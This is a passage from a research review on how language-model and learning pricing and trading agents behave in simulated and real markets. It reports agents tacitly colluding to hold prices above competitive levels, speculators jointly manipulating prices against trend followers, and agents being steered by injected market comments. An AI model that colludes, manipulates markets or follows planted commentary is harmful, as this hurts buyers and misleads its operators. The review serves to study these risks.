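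Agents can more easily lead rivals to high prices when those rivals are predictable, even if they undercut. Bichler and colleagues found that language model agents facing simple undercutting rules soon learned to post a high price, and the rival's price then stayed just below it. They saw a similar pattern between two language model agents in their market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. One agent saw the raw price history, while the other could not see its rival's prices and worked from a summary of past results. The first set a high price, and the second learned how far below it to stay. Occasionally, the first agent briefly cut its price to win some sales or returned to the highest price allowed. The prices never settled, but both agents' prices could stay above cost.

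### Models of different sizes

When a large model was paired with a smaller one, the price rose by 21%, almost as much as the 22% for two large models, but took more than twice as long to settle. Both models are versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on the Qwen family, so they differ much less than two competing companies' products might.

In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds and the smaller one 83 times. The larger model often wrote about avoiding a price war, and the smaller one gradually moved towards its price, so they call the larger model the leader. By the end, however, the larger model was charging 1.75 and earning about 34 a round, while the smaller one was charging about 1.80 and earning 30. The original leader had therefore taken over the follower's more profitable position.

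### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues found that the price rise grew from 22% with two patient agents to 36% with three, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. The increase from two to three is unexpected because more sellers should make collusion harder. Each gets a smaller share of the monopoly profit, and a seller that cheats can take customers from more rivals.

Part of this pattern comes from the way they measured it. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives a lower competitive price and a higher monopoly price as more sellers enter:

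| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over the market's own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Measured this way, four sellers kept prices up about as much as two sellers did, and five still charged well above the competitive price. The five-seller figure is again the lowest price in the final round, so the average price was higher.

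The result for three sellers remains surprising because they reached the monopoly price exactly. This may be because that price, 2.00, is a round number. In one run, an agent justified 2.00 by saying that it matched its competitors' prices. If the agents were drawn to 2.00 as a focal point, they may have found the monopoly price by luck. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, and doing the same here would test this explanation. At a scale of 3.2, the monopoly price would be 6.40, which stands out much less.

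Five sellers seem to have done worse because the agents had trouble agreeing on a price in the first place. With five sellers, they wrote more about being undercut and watching for falling prices. Impatience is an unlikely explanation, because the discount factor in the prompts was 0.95, and by the usual calculation five rational sellers could sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor of only 0.62.

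The number of sellers may also matter less for other models. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms using GPT-4 chose how much to produce. The market price stayed above the competitive level in all three experiments, mainly because the leading firms cut their output.

### Four companies' models in one market

Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested differences between models more directly. Each market had four sellers, which used the cheapest available models from the Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Of the eleven combinations tested, four used a single model, six split the sellers evenly between two models, and one used all four. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. Every seller received the same instructions and the same table of everyone's prices over the last 20 rounds, along with its own sales, profits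 and notes.

The profit score is again 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. If mixing models made no difference, each mixed market would score about the average of what its models score in markets where every firm uses the same model.

| Models in the market | Score | Average of the models' own markets | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
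| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Overall, the mixed markets scored 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixing raised the score wherever two sellers used Gemini and lowered it everywhere else. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average and GPT at 1.87. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude barely changed theirs. Gemini's prices started highest and stopped falling at a higher level, so its rivals' prices settled higher too.

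Fear of retaliation can't explain much of this. When a rival newly undercut it after round 30, Gemini cut its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. A seller facing three rivals at the monopoly price could have raised its profit by about 70% by charging 1.50. The agents that undercut Gemini mostly stayed just a few cents below it.

These differences of a few cents determined which sellers profited more. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but DeepSeek's sellers scored 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than every partner, Claude earned more than Gemini and GPT, and Gemini earned more than GPT. In the market with all four models, Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find one that gained little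 from doing so, while the firm that gained most might never have raised its price.

GPT disrupted every market it was in by repeatedly moving its price a little towards its rivals', to which they responded. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of 120 without it. This did not always help buyers, since Gemini and GPT together still charged about the monopoly price on average. Buyers did best when all four models were in the market, with consumer surplus 94% of the way from the monopoly level to the competitive level.

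The individual comparisons are weaker evidence than the general pattern. None of the seven mixing effects passes Lee's main significance test after correction for multiple comparisons, although the effect of mixing all four models passes a second test. The result for Gemini and GPT also reversed between two batches of ten runs, with an average score of 0.05 in the first and 0.65 in the second.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

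In the studies by Keppo and colleagues and by Lee, high prices survived when one agent held its price steady and the others priced slightly below it. High prices were hardest to maintain when an agent kept changing its price, as the Q-learning algorithm and GPT did. These results are more similar than the studies' conclusions, since Keppo and colleagues present collusion as fragile when agents differ, while Lee finds that differences have no consistent effect.

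The same division of roles appeared when Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different instructions. The agent with the profit wording charged more than the one reminded about undercutting, but earned less. It also charged less than it did against a rival with the same profit wording, so it lowered its price part of the way towards its rival's.

The studies also measured prices at different points in a run. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once prices had been close together for 100 rounds, so runs with two patient agents typically ended after about 195 rounds. Runs with five sellers or a Q-learning algorithm continued to round 1,000. Keystone's o3-mini agents took at least 500 rounds to fall to the competitive price, so some of the gap between Keppo and colleagues' pairings could arise because prices had more time to fall in the longer runs. Lee decided against stopping runs early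 because a pilot showed that this would miss late price changes more often for some models than for others.

### Which kinds of sameness matter most?

The percentages for patience, data, algorithm and model size can't be ranked as they stand, because Keppo and colleagues varied some of them much more than others. A firm with a discount factor of 0 places no value on future profits. Real competitors are more likely to have discount factors of, say, 0.95 and 0.99, and either is high enough to sustain the monopoly price in this market. A difference that small might have no effect. The two versions of DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, were closely related.

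Which difference lowers prices more also depends on the model. Unequal data lowered prices more than unequal patience did for DeepSeek-R1, but less for GPT-5-mini.

Firms don't seem to need the same model to coordinate. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared three models in a market where two firms choose how much to make of two products. They scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised and divided the market than they would under competition. Pairs using the same model averaged between 2.80 and 3.20, and pairs using models from different companies averaged between 2.93 and 3.60. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply, which gave even unrelated models an obvious way to divide the market that firms competing on price over identical products would not have.

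How each agent responds to being undercut may matter more than whether the agents are alike. Four Claude sellers soon settled, while an equally uniform group of four GPT sellers never did. Access to rivals' prices probably matters too, since an agent needs them to follow those prices closely. But that information helps a seller undercut as well as cooperate, and the informed DeepSeek-R1 agent undercut its rivals.

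### The same feed, read by different models

Lee's markets are the closest test of what happens when rivals read the same feed but use different models. Every seller saw identical instructions and the same price table, yet average prices in the mixed markets ranged from 1.41 to 2.08, compared with a competitive price of 1.33. Even with a shared feed, then, the price depends heavily on which models the firms choose, and using several companies' models doesn't guarantee competition.

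Every seller in these markets saw the price table, so the experiment cannot show how much the table contributed. Measuring that would require four versions of the same market, with identical or different models and with the table shown to all sellers or to none. No published experiment has tested all four. The table also contained only the sellers' own past prices, whereas a commercial feed might include demand forecasts or recommended prices.

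These experiments also didn't let firms change models after seeing their results. A firm using Gemini alongside DeepSeek sellers would see its rivals earning more and might switch to DeepSeek. If both Gemini firms switched, the market would contain only DeepSeek agents, whose average score was 0.24. The two firms would then earn less than the 0.59 they scored while their rivals were undercutting them.

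## What happens when agents read the same news, documents or published outputs?

Agents that read the same material tend to make the same mistakes, and these add up, whereas independent mistakes would cancel out. In simulated markets, traders run by language models priced a share well when their information was sound, and very badly when they all read the same false commentary. Most of these agents gained nothing by matching one another, so their behaviour was correlated but not coordinated. Coordination becomes possible when the shared material records what the agents have done, as prices and published answers do.

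### Errors that more traders cannot remove

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's order into a part that corrects mispricing and a remainder. If a share trades at 100 but is worth 120, the gap is 20, and

order = λ × gap + remainder

Here λ is the slope of the line that best fits the trader's orders to the gap. The remainder is everything else that affects the order, such as a recent price trend, a shortage of cash or the tone of an analyst's note. It averages zero and, because of how λ is defined, has no correlation with the gap.

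The price in this model moves with the average order, so the average remainder pushes it off course. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's remainder and ρ the average correlation between two traders' remainders. With N traders, the variance of the average contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, all divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second term, ρσ², does not depend on N. Ross and colleagues call it the risk floor.

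They estimated it by giving seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which differed in the gap, the price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

| Traders | Variance at this correlation | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
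| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0 |

An unlimited number of these traders would average out their errors only about as well as two independent ones.

Ross and colleagues found that the correlation between two models rose with their general capability, whether capability was measured by a knowledge and reasoning test or by users' ratings. Having the same provider did not significantly predict the correlation, but in the much larger sample of Kim and colleagues, both capability and a shared company mattered. Ross and colleagues compared 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the pairs contain less independent evidence than the significance tests assume.

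A higher correlation does not always mean a higher floor. If better models halved σ² while ρ rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the floor would fall by a quarter. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both σ² and ρ, but they report only how ρ changed, so their results don't establish that the floor is higher for better models.

Some of the measured correlation also comes from shared context. All seven models read the same trends and analysts' views, and any common response to these counts as part of the remainder. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues separate the variance that models of one family share (σₐ²) from the variance that comes from conditions common to all agents (σₚ²). In a large market divided equally among K unrelated families, their assumptions give a floor of

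σₐ²/K + σₚ²

Using more kinds of model reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Even identical starting portfolios contribute to the second term, because agents then run out of cash or shares at about the same time.

### Sound information and false commentary

Correlated trading can make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share was worth 100 at first, 120 from round 33 and 90 from round 66. All the model agents in each market ran on the same model. Each agent saw recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the share's value. The other traders bought and sold at random.

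The price stayed closer to the share's value as model agents replaced more of the random traders. In markets with only model agents, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini traded most strongly on the gap between price and value. Sonnet, the most capable of the three by general measures, traded least strongly on it, and this caution led to the largest error.

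In another version, every agent also read eight market comments each round. Generic comments that pointed in different directions did little harm. But when all eight said the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high, the agents often traded the wrong way. Suppose the estimate is correct at 120 and the share trades at 100. An agent that trusts the estimate buys, while one that trusts the comments values the share at 92 to 96 and sells.

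Every order moved the price towards the share's value with the generic comments, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did with the false ones. In markets with only model agents, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

The agents could do little to check the comments, which told them to trade on the lower estimate. People might have followed the comments too, but the experiment had no human comparison. It also didn't test the effect of sharing, because the two versions differed only in what the comments said, and every agent read the same comments in each. To measure that effect, an experimenter could give each agent its own comments, with some overstating the value and others understating it by as much. Rewording one false claim for each agent would not be enough, because all the errors would still be in the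 same direction.

### Do models follow the crowd?

Traders can also end up on the same side of the market by herding, which means ignoring private information to follow other traders. Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee, found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026) that language models herded less than people. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had published in 2009, using four language models in place of 32 financial professionals.

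A share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each informed trader sees all the earlier trades and receives a private signal of the share's value that is right 70% of the time. Before learning the signal, the trader decides what to do if it is good or bad. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

In the first version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so the price fully reflects earlier trades and each trader does best by following its own signal. The models planned to follow their signals in 61% of their decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The models never herded. When they ignored their signals and traded anyway, they went against the crowd.

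Herding can be profitable in the second version, where news arrives only 15% of the time. Without news, the share is worth 50 and everyone trades at random. A trader with a signal knows that there is news and that each earlier trade had a 95% chance of coming from another informed trader. The market maker doesn't know whether there is news, so it moves the price too little.

Suppose the record shows four buys and one sell, and the price has reached 62. If the share is worth 100, the probability that a given trader buys is

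0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05/3 ≈ 0.68

If the share is worth 0, the probability of a buy is about 0.30. Each buy therefore multiplies the odds of a high value by about 2.26, and each sell divides them by the same amount. After four buys and a sell, the odds are about 11.5 to 1. If the trader's own signal is bad, they fall to 4.9 to 1, but the share is still worth 83 on average, so the trader should buy at 62 whatever its signal. In this situation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only its own signal, valued the share at 30 after a bad one, and planned to sell.

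The next table compares the professionals with the models, both with their original instructions and with extra guidance on maximising profit.

| Planned behaviour in the second version | Professionals | Models | Models with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herd when profitable | 4% | 0% | 47% |
| Herd when unprofitable | 2% | 0% | 0% |

In most of the remaining decisions, the models did not trade or ignored the signal in some other way. With the original instructions, herding would have been profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they missed every one of these chances. The guidance made them herd in almost half of all decisions and raised their average expected payoff from 3.80 to 14.95. Trading firms have an obvious reason to give their agents similar guidance, so agents in commercial use may herd more than these models did with the original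 instructions.

The experiment also gave each trader a separate signal. Hansen and Lee distinguish herding from what economists call spurious herding, in which many traders happen to have the same private information. An agent that relies on its own information adds variety to a market only if that information differs from what other agents have. If nine agents follow independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong at once about 10% of the time. If all nine follow the same report, which is also right 70% of the time, they will all be wrong 30% of the time.

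These results are therefore compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. In both experiments the models relied heavily on the information they were given, so they stayed apart when that information differed and converged when it was the same.

Even the label on a signal can lead agents to make the same mistake. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the models followed the signal in 98.5% of decisions. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the share fell to 51%, and in another 25% of decisions the models planned to buy on bad news and sell on good. A data vendor with a confusing colour code could mislead many clients' agents at once, even if its data were correct.

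### Speculators who watch the same price

A market price is shared context too, and traders can use it to monitor one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators that all know an asset's true value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. The more they buy, the higher the price they pay.

Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth 12 more than the market expects, and every share they buy raises the price by 1. If each maximises its own immediate profit, each buys 4 shares. The price rises by 8, and each earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. If each bought only 3, the price would rise by 6 and each would earn 18. But if one buys 3, the other does best by buying 4.5, which earns it 20.25. Buying less is therefore as hard for the speculators to sustain as a high price is for competing sellers.

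When there was little random trading to obscure the price, the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three quarters of the gain that a perfect cartel would make. To see how the algorithms sustained this, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price in finished runs. A tiny disturbance had no effect, but larger ones made the algorithms trade aggressively in the next round and, to a lesser extent, in the round after. This resembles Green and Porter's trigger strategy.

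When Dou and colleagues then hid the previous round's price from the algorithms, the gain from collusion fell to zero. Few experiments test a shared input so directly, and this one shows that the speculators needed the common record to sustain their restraint. Both speculators also used the same algorithm and settings, which Dou and colleagues consider helpful but not necessary for collusion.

With a lot of random trading, profits were again above the competitive level, but for a different reason. Large orders produce more variable results. If one happens to do badly, the algorithm gives that order size a low score and stops using it, so the score is never corrected. If one happens to do well, the algorithm uses that size again and the luck averages out. Over time, the algorithms settle on orders that are too small. They didn't react when the researchers disturbed the price, so the higher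 profits of both algorithms came from a learning error they shared.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" is the wrong word when there is no agreement or intent. When there is little random trading, the speculators' behaviour still fits the economic definition of tacit collusion, because each holds back in response to what the other would do. The overcautious trading does not fit that definition.

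Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, considers the simulations a credible guide to real markets, since algorithms cannot distinguish between the two. But real markets may differ from the simulated ones, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle while the rules and the kinds of traders stayed the same. At one round per second, that would take between eight months and about 1,600 years. Firms could train their algorithms in simulations first, but algorithms trained against different opponents might not cooperate when they met.

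Algorithms that plan ahead may also learn to manipulate prices together. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulations in which speculators trade alongside investors who follow price trends. The speculators buy together after good news, push the price above the share's value and later sell to the trend followers, who lose money. They coordinate both steps without communicating, by responding to the same price record that draws in the trend followers.

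Learning from the same prices can also reduce traders' profits. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a large number of AI traders who have no private information and learn only from prices. Given enough experimentation, they all converge on one strategy, even if they start with different settings, because they learn from the same prices. As more of them use it, each trader's profit falls towards zero. Each is too small to influence the price alone, so none can deter the others from trading.

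### Influence through a common document

People can influence pricing agents by changing how they present market information, without telling the agents what price to set. Lee and Park tested this on twelve models in simulated markets (*Market Signal Injection*, 2026). They altered the format of numbers, the order of competitors or the mood of a short market comment. The agents' instructions already specified demand, so the comments added no useful information.

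The comments had the largest effects. Some pessimistic comments pushed profits far below the competitive level, while neutral text in the same place generally had a much smaller effect. Larger models were not consistently harder to influence. The effects also spread to rival sellers, which read unaltered information but responded to the affected agent's prices. Deleting the comments before the agent read them removed their effect, but in a real market this could also remove useful news.

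Lee and Park altered the input of only one seller. A false report that reaches every seller could have quite different results, as the earlier example with linear demand shows. In that example, the competitive price is 4 and each seller earns 18. Suppose one seller reads a false market report and comes to believe that the first term in demand is 14 instead of 10. That seller charges about 5.07 and its better-informed rival about 4.27. The misinformed seller's profit falls to 16.8, and its rival's rises to 21.3.

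If both sellers believe the report, both charge 5.33 and each earns 20.2, almost the monopoly profit of 20.25. The mistake lowers a seller's profit if it alone makes it, but raises its profit if its rival makes it too. The sellers benefit from correlated behaviour without coordinating, since neither is threatening the other or trying to match its price. This behaviour would last only as long as they trusted the report more than their own results, because each would sell 4.67 units when it expected to sell 8.67.

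Anyone who controls a source that many agents read could therefore move all their decisions in one direction, without knowing who the readers are or having access to their software. An honest editor could do the same by accident. The influence is greater when agents have few other sources and when their rivals' responses reinforce the change, as they do in price competition. This conclusion combines Lee and Park's evidence about one reader with the economics of rivals' responses, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

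Operators may not discover this influence by asking agents what they believe. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Positive images raised the rate at which they chose the risky asset by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the probability of success they reported.

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a shared retrieval corpus. A suitable test would give every group of agents the same model and questions. In some groups, all the agents would search one collection, while in others each agent would search its own collection, with the same facts in different documents. The test would also have to record which passages each agent retrieved, because two agents can search the same collection and read different parts of it. Ezaki and colleagues made a similar comparison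 with shared and private identifiers, but an identifier contains no facts or opinions about a market.

### Following what others have published

When agents read a public record of their own forecasts, reviews or prices, an early choice can influence many later ones because the record, unlike an outside publisher's report, changes as agents add to it.

An agent's training and prompt may make an option stand out by default, as a focal point. An option may also stand out because the agent can see that others have chosen it, which the philosopher David Lewis called precedent. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026) reports evidence of both in groups of agent copies that could meet on the pages of a shared wiki. Larger groups coordinated more often.

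Precedent can turn a slight shared preference into a universal one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that populations of language models settle on naming conventions without a central coordinator.

A simplified naming game shows how this can happen. Agents meet in random pairs, call an object either A or B, and gain if they use the same name. Each agent then adopts the name it heard more often in its last three meetings. If a share x of agents currently uses A, the probability that at least two of three partners use it is

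x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³

If the share of agents using A starts at 60%, it rises to 65%, then 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%, and soon every agent uses A. If the share starts at 40%, A disappears just as quickly, so the agents coordinate in both cases.

The default preference matters here mainly because it sets the starting point. If the agents' training makes 60% of them choose A, A becomes the convention, but a modest early push toward B would make B the convention instead. A public record could make this even faster, because agents that read all the early choices and followed the majority would agree after one round. Whoever posted most often at the start would then have the most influence over the result.

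Models don't always follow precedent. Hansen and Lee's traders could see everyone's earlier trades but mostly ignored them until they received guidance. These traders had to work out what earlier trades implied about the share's value, whereas an agent in a naming game gains directly by matching others. It is also unclear whether precedent explains why Anthropic's pricing agents matched one another's prices on a public board.

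An experimenter could separate default preferences from precedent by choosing the first few entries on such a board at random. If later prices followed those entries, precedent would be the cause. If later prices were the same whatever the first entries were, the agents' default preferences or the market's costs and demand would be the better explanation. Starting some boards above the competitive price and others below it would also show whether agents copy high prices more readily than low ones, which matters more to buyers than whether the prices match.

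## What has been measured in real markets?

Researchers have measured what happens when private investors can ask ChatGPT for advice, and when petrol stations and landlords buy pricing software that predates language model agents. No published study appears to have measured how language model agents affect a real market when rival firms let them trade or set prices on their own.

### When ChatGPT stops working

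Investors who use ChatGPT probably differ from other investors in age, wealth and willingness to take risks, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the chatbot's effect. An outage cuts off all users at once, usually for technical reasons unrelated to share prices. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. They lasted 16 to 390 minutes, or about 100 minutes on average.

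For each stock, the study splits every outage into five-minute windows and compares them with the same times on the previous five trading days. On 20 March 2023, for instance, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 and was still down when the market closed at 16:00, which gave 40 windows. The comparison windows came from 13, 14, 16 and 17 March. The study excluded 15 March because ChatGPT had also failed that day. The final sample has about 1.56 million observations of 2,340 stocks.

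Trading records don't name the traders, but the price often shows that a trade came from a private investor, or retail trader. Brokers tend to send retail orders to dealers off the exchange, who improve on the market price by a fraction of a cent. The study counts trades at such prices as retail trades.

| Measure | During outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | Down 5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | Down 6.3% |
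| Share of price movement within an industry that one common factor explains | 14.1%, compared with 20.8% |
| The same share for the whole market | 11.4%, compared with 17.0% |
| Volatility specific to one firm | Down 12.1% |
| Volatility common to an industry | Down 20.6% |
| Volatility common to the market | Down 27.5% |
| Effective spread, a measure of trading costs | Down 4.4% |
| One-sidedness of retail orders | No clear change |

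Three measures of disagreement between investors also rose. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer" that brings private investors' opinions closer together. Their errors then push many shares in the same direction instead of cancelling out, as in the risk floor that Ross and colleagues calculated.

The measures of disagreement are indirect because they rely on unusual trading volume in a stock. The orders themselves test herding more directly, and they don't clearly support it. If ChatGPT sent its users to the same side of the market, retail orders should be more one-sided when it is working, but the study found no significant change in the gap between buys and sells. An average window had 65 retail trades. If 65 traders each tossed a coin to choose between buying and selling, the gap would average about 10% of all trades. A correlation of only 0.05 between any two traders'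 choices would double it to about 20%.

The study did find that the balance of buying and selling swung more from one window to the next during outages. This might mean that ChatGPT normally steadies the balance, but having fewer trades also makes it swing more. For the coin tossers, a 6.3% fall in the number of trades would raise the standard deviation from 0.124 to 0.128 without any change in how they decide. That is about two thirds of the 0.006 increase in the study.

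### Could outage days just have been quiet days?

Common movement and market-wide volatility are also lower on days with little economic news, and the size of the effect makes this explanation hard to dismiss. A 27.5% fall in volatility is a fall of about 47% in variance (1 − 0.725²). If the outages caused all of it, ChatGPT's users were responsible for almost half of the variance in market-wide price movements in 2023 and 2024. It would be strange for them to have so much influence without visibly changing the balance of retail orders.

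The comparison days can themselves be unusual. For the outage on 20 March 2023, they were the turbulent days just after Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March, and that outage made up nearly a tenth of all the outage time. The sample contains 2,340 stocks, but they all share the same market on any given day, so the evidence on market-wide volatility comes from only 21 events.

Xiaoxue He ran several checks on the fall in retail trading during ChatGPT outages. The fall hardly changed after excluding the four outages that coincided with inflation figures or minutes from the Federal Reserve. In a test that used the day before each outage instead, the effect was no longer significant, though the number of trades still fell somewhat (a t-statistic of −1.64, compared with −2.40 for the real outages). The fall in trading is therefore fairly credible. It shows that some people used ChatGPT when they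 traded, but not that ChatGPT gave them the same opinion.

### Better information or shared overreaction?

Traders can trade in the same direction because they have all learned something true. The study tested for this by tracking later prices, which should hold if the trading was informed and reverse if it was an overreaction. When ChatGPT was available, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes after heavy retail selling but recovered over the next three to five days. This pattern was weaker during outages, which suggests that ChatGPT contributes to overreaction, although the differences were only marginally significant.

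Retail buying gives the opposite result. The difference was clearest after three days, when prices had fallen following purchases made during ChatGPT outages but not following purchases made at normal times. By the same reasoning, buyers overreacted more when ChatGPT was unavailable.

The evidence on trading costs is ambiguous too. When ChatGPT was down, private investors traded more strongly against overnight price movements, which makes it easier for others to find someone to trade with. Xiaoxue He suggests this is why spreads narrowed. But dealers also narrow their spreads when they are less worried about trading with someone who knows more than they do. An outage would reduce that worry if ChatGPT helps people trade on better information, and several earlier papers that the study cites find that AI tools support more informed trading.

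*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* combines the two views. During outages, prices took longer to absorb information. Companies with more exposure to ChatGPT had larger gains in market efficiency after its launch, but the gains peaked about ten and a half months later. In the paper's theory, chatbots improve the information behind each order but also make traders' errors more alike, so efficiency first rises and then falls as more people use them. The peak fits this theory but doesn't establish it, because rival chatbots and newer versions of ChatGPT arrived in the same period.

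Xiaoxue He also cites work by Even-Tov and colleagues, which found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile. This seems to contradict the outage results, but it may concern a different correlation. If a chatbot recommended the same diversified portfolio to everyone, investors' portfolios would become more alike even as the shares within each one became less correlated.

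### Advice, prompts and posts

ChatGPT's users shared a model, but nobody knows how much context they shared, because the study has no record of prompts or answers. Outages had a weaker effect on selling for companies that had been in the news more, which suggests that context made a difference. Xiaoxue He suggests that users' questions and ChatGPT's answers may have varied more when more material was available.

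The study also has no data on individual accounts, so it can't show that the people who used ChatGPT were the ones whose trades became more alike. It covers only ChatGPT, so investors who switched to another chatbot during an outage would make the measured effect too small. It leaves out stocks that private investors seldom trade.

The evidence is weaker still for autonomous agents. People who read the same answer can act on it differently, ignore it, ask again or wait. Agents that place their own orders could act on a shared answer faster and more uniformly. In an outage, private investors without ChatGPT fall back on their own judgment, but an agent without its model either stops or follows its operator's backup rule.

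People also share what models have written. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, compared AI-assisted posts on two websites where investors exchange views. On Seeking Alpha, which publishes investment analysis, the sentiment of these posts predicted later returns, and AI use was associated with more informative retail trading. On WallStreetBets, a forum known for speculative enthusiasm, AI-assisted posts were associated with emotional language and the spread of sentiment, and were followed by higher trading volume and volatility.

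These are associations. On WallStreetBets, people turned to AI after surges in retail buying, so the excitement may have produced both the posts and the volatility. Every reader of such websites, including an AI agent, sees the same published output, but whether it improves their decisions seems to depend on where it comes from.

### Bots that a model wrote but does not run

Generative AI may have similar effects in cryptocurrency markets. Ballestero and colleagues cite *When AI Fails*, a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, as field evidence that access to generative AI led to algorithmic monoculture there. However, software does much of the trading in these markets, and *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) shows that software can depend on a language model without consulting it during a trade.

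AIDA, the AI Incident and Disruption Archive, is a registry of 5,868 separate incidents at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026. Wu matched it with the public records of Ethereum, a blockchain where anyone can see trades and the release of new trading programs. Wu followed bots that profit from the state of the market or the order of transactions. Arbitrage bots buy an asset in one trading pool and sell it for more in another. Others trade just before and after somebody else's order, or repay an underfunded loan in exchange for its collateral at a discount.

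On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, 33% fewer addresses than usual released a new trading program. Two days later, 34% fewer than usual did, perhaps because the outage had interrupted programs at an earlier stage of development. The same operators released other kinds of program at about the normal rate. Arbitrage during outages at all vendors continued at 99% of its usual rate, plus or minus about three percentage points.

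The likely reason is speed, since a successful bot has to decide within milliseconds and a call to a cloud-based language model takes several seconds. Operators apparently use the models to write and test their bots, which then run without calling a model.

Some results are less clear. On Base, a cheaper network connected to Ethereum, operators released fewer programs during OpenAI's outages, but the hourly number of new trading programs didn't change when Wu counted outages at all vendors. Loan liquidations fell to about a quarter of their usual rate in the main sample and half in a larger one. Liquidations come in bursts when prices drop, so the outages may have happened between bursts. Wu doesn't explain the shortfall.

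If one model writes trading bots for a hundred operators, it may build the same strategy or the same mistake into all of them. The bots will keep trading the same way while the model is offline, so a study of outages could miss how similar the model had made them. Wu did not measure how similarly the bots trade.

More traders don't guarantee more varied software. The number of active arbitrage addresses on Ethereum rose from 914 in late 2024 to 3,749 in the third quarter of 2026, and the share of trades made by the busiest 50 fell from 80% to 50%. But many of the new operators may have relied on the same few models, and the blockchain doesn't record which models they used.

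### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software lets researchers study competition better, because a rival's adoption should matter if the software changes how firms respond to each other. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) made the first field estimate, using German petrol stations, whose prices are public by law. Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available in Germany in 2017.

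Stations don't announce that they have bought such software, so the researchers inferred it from their behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four signs they used:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to rivals
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

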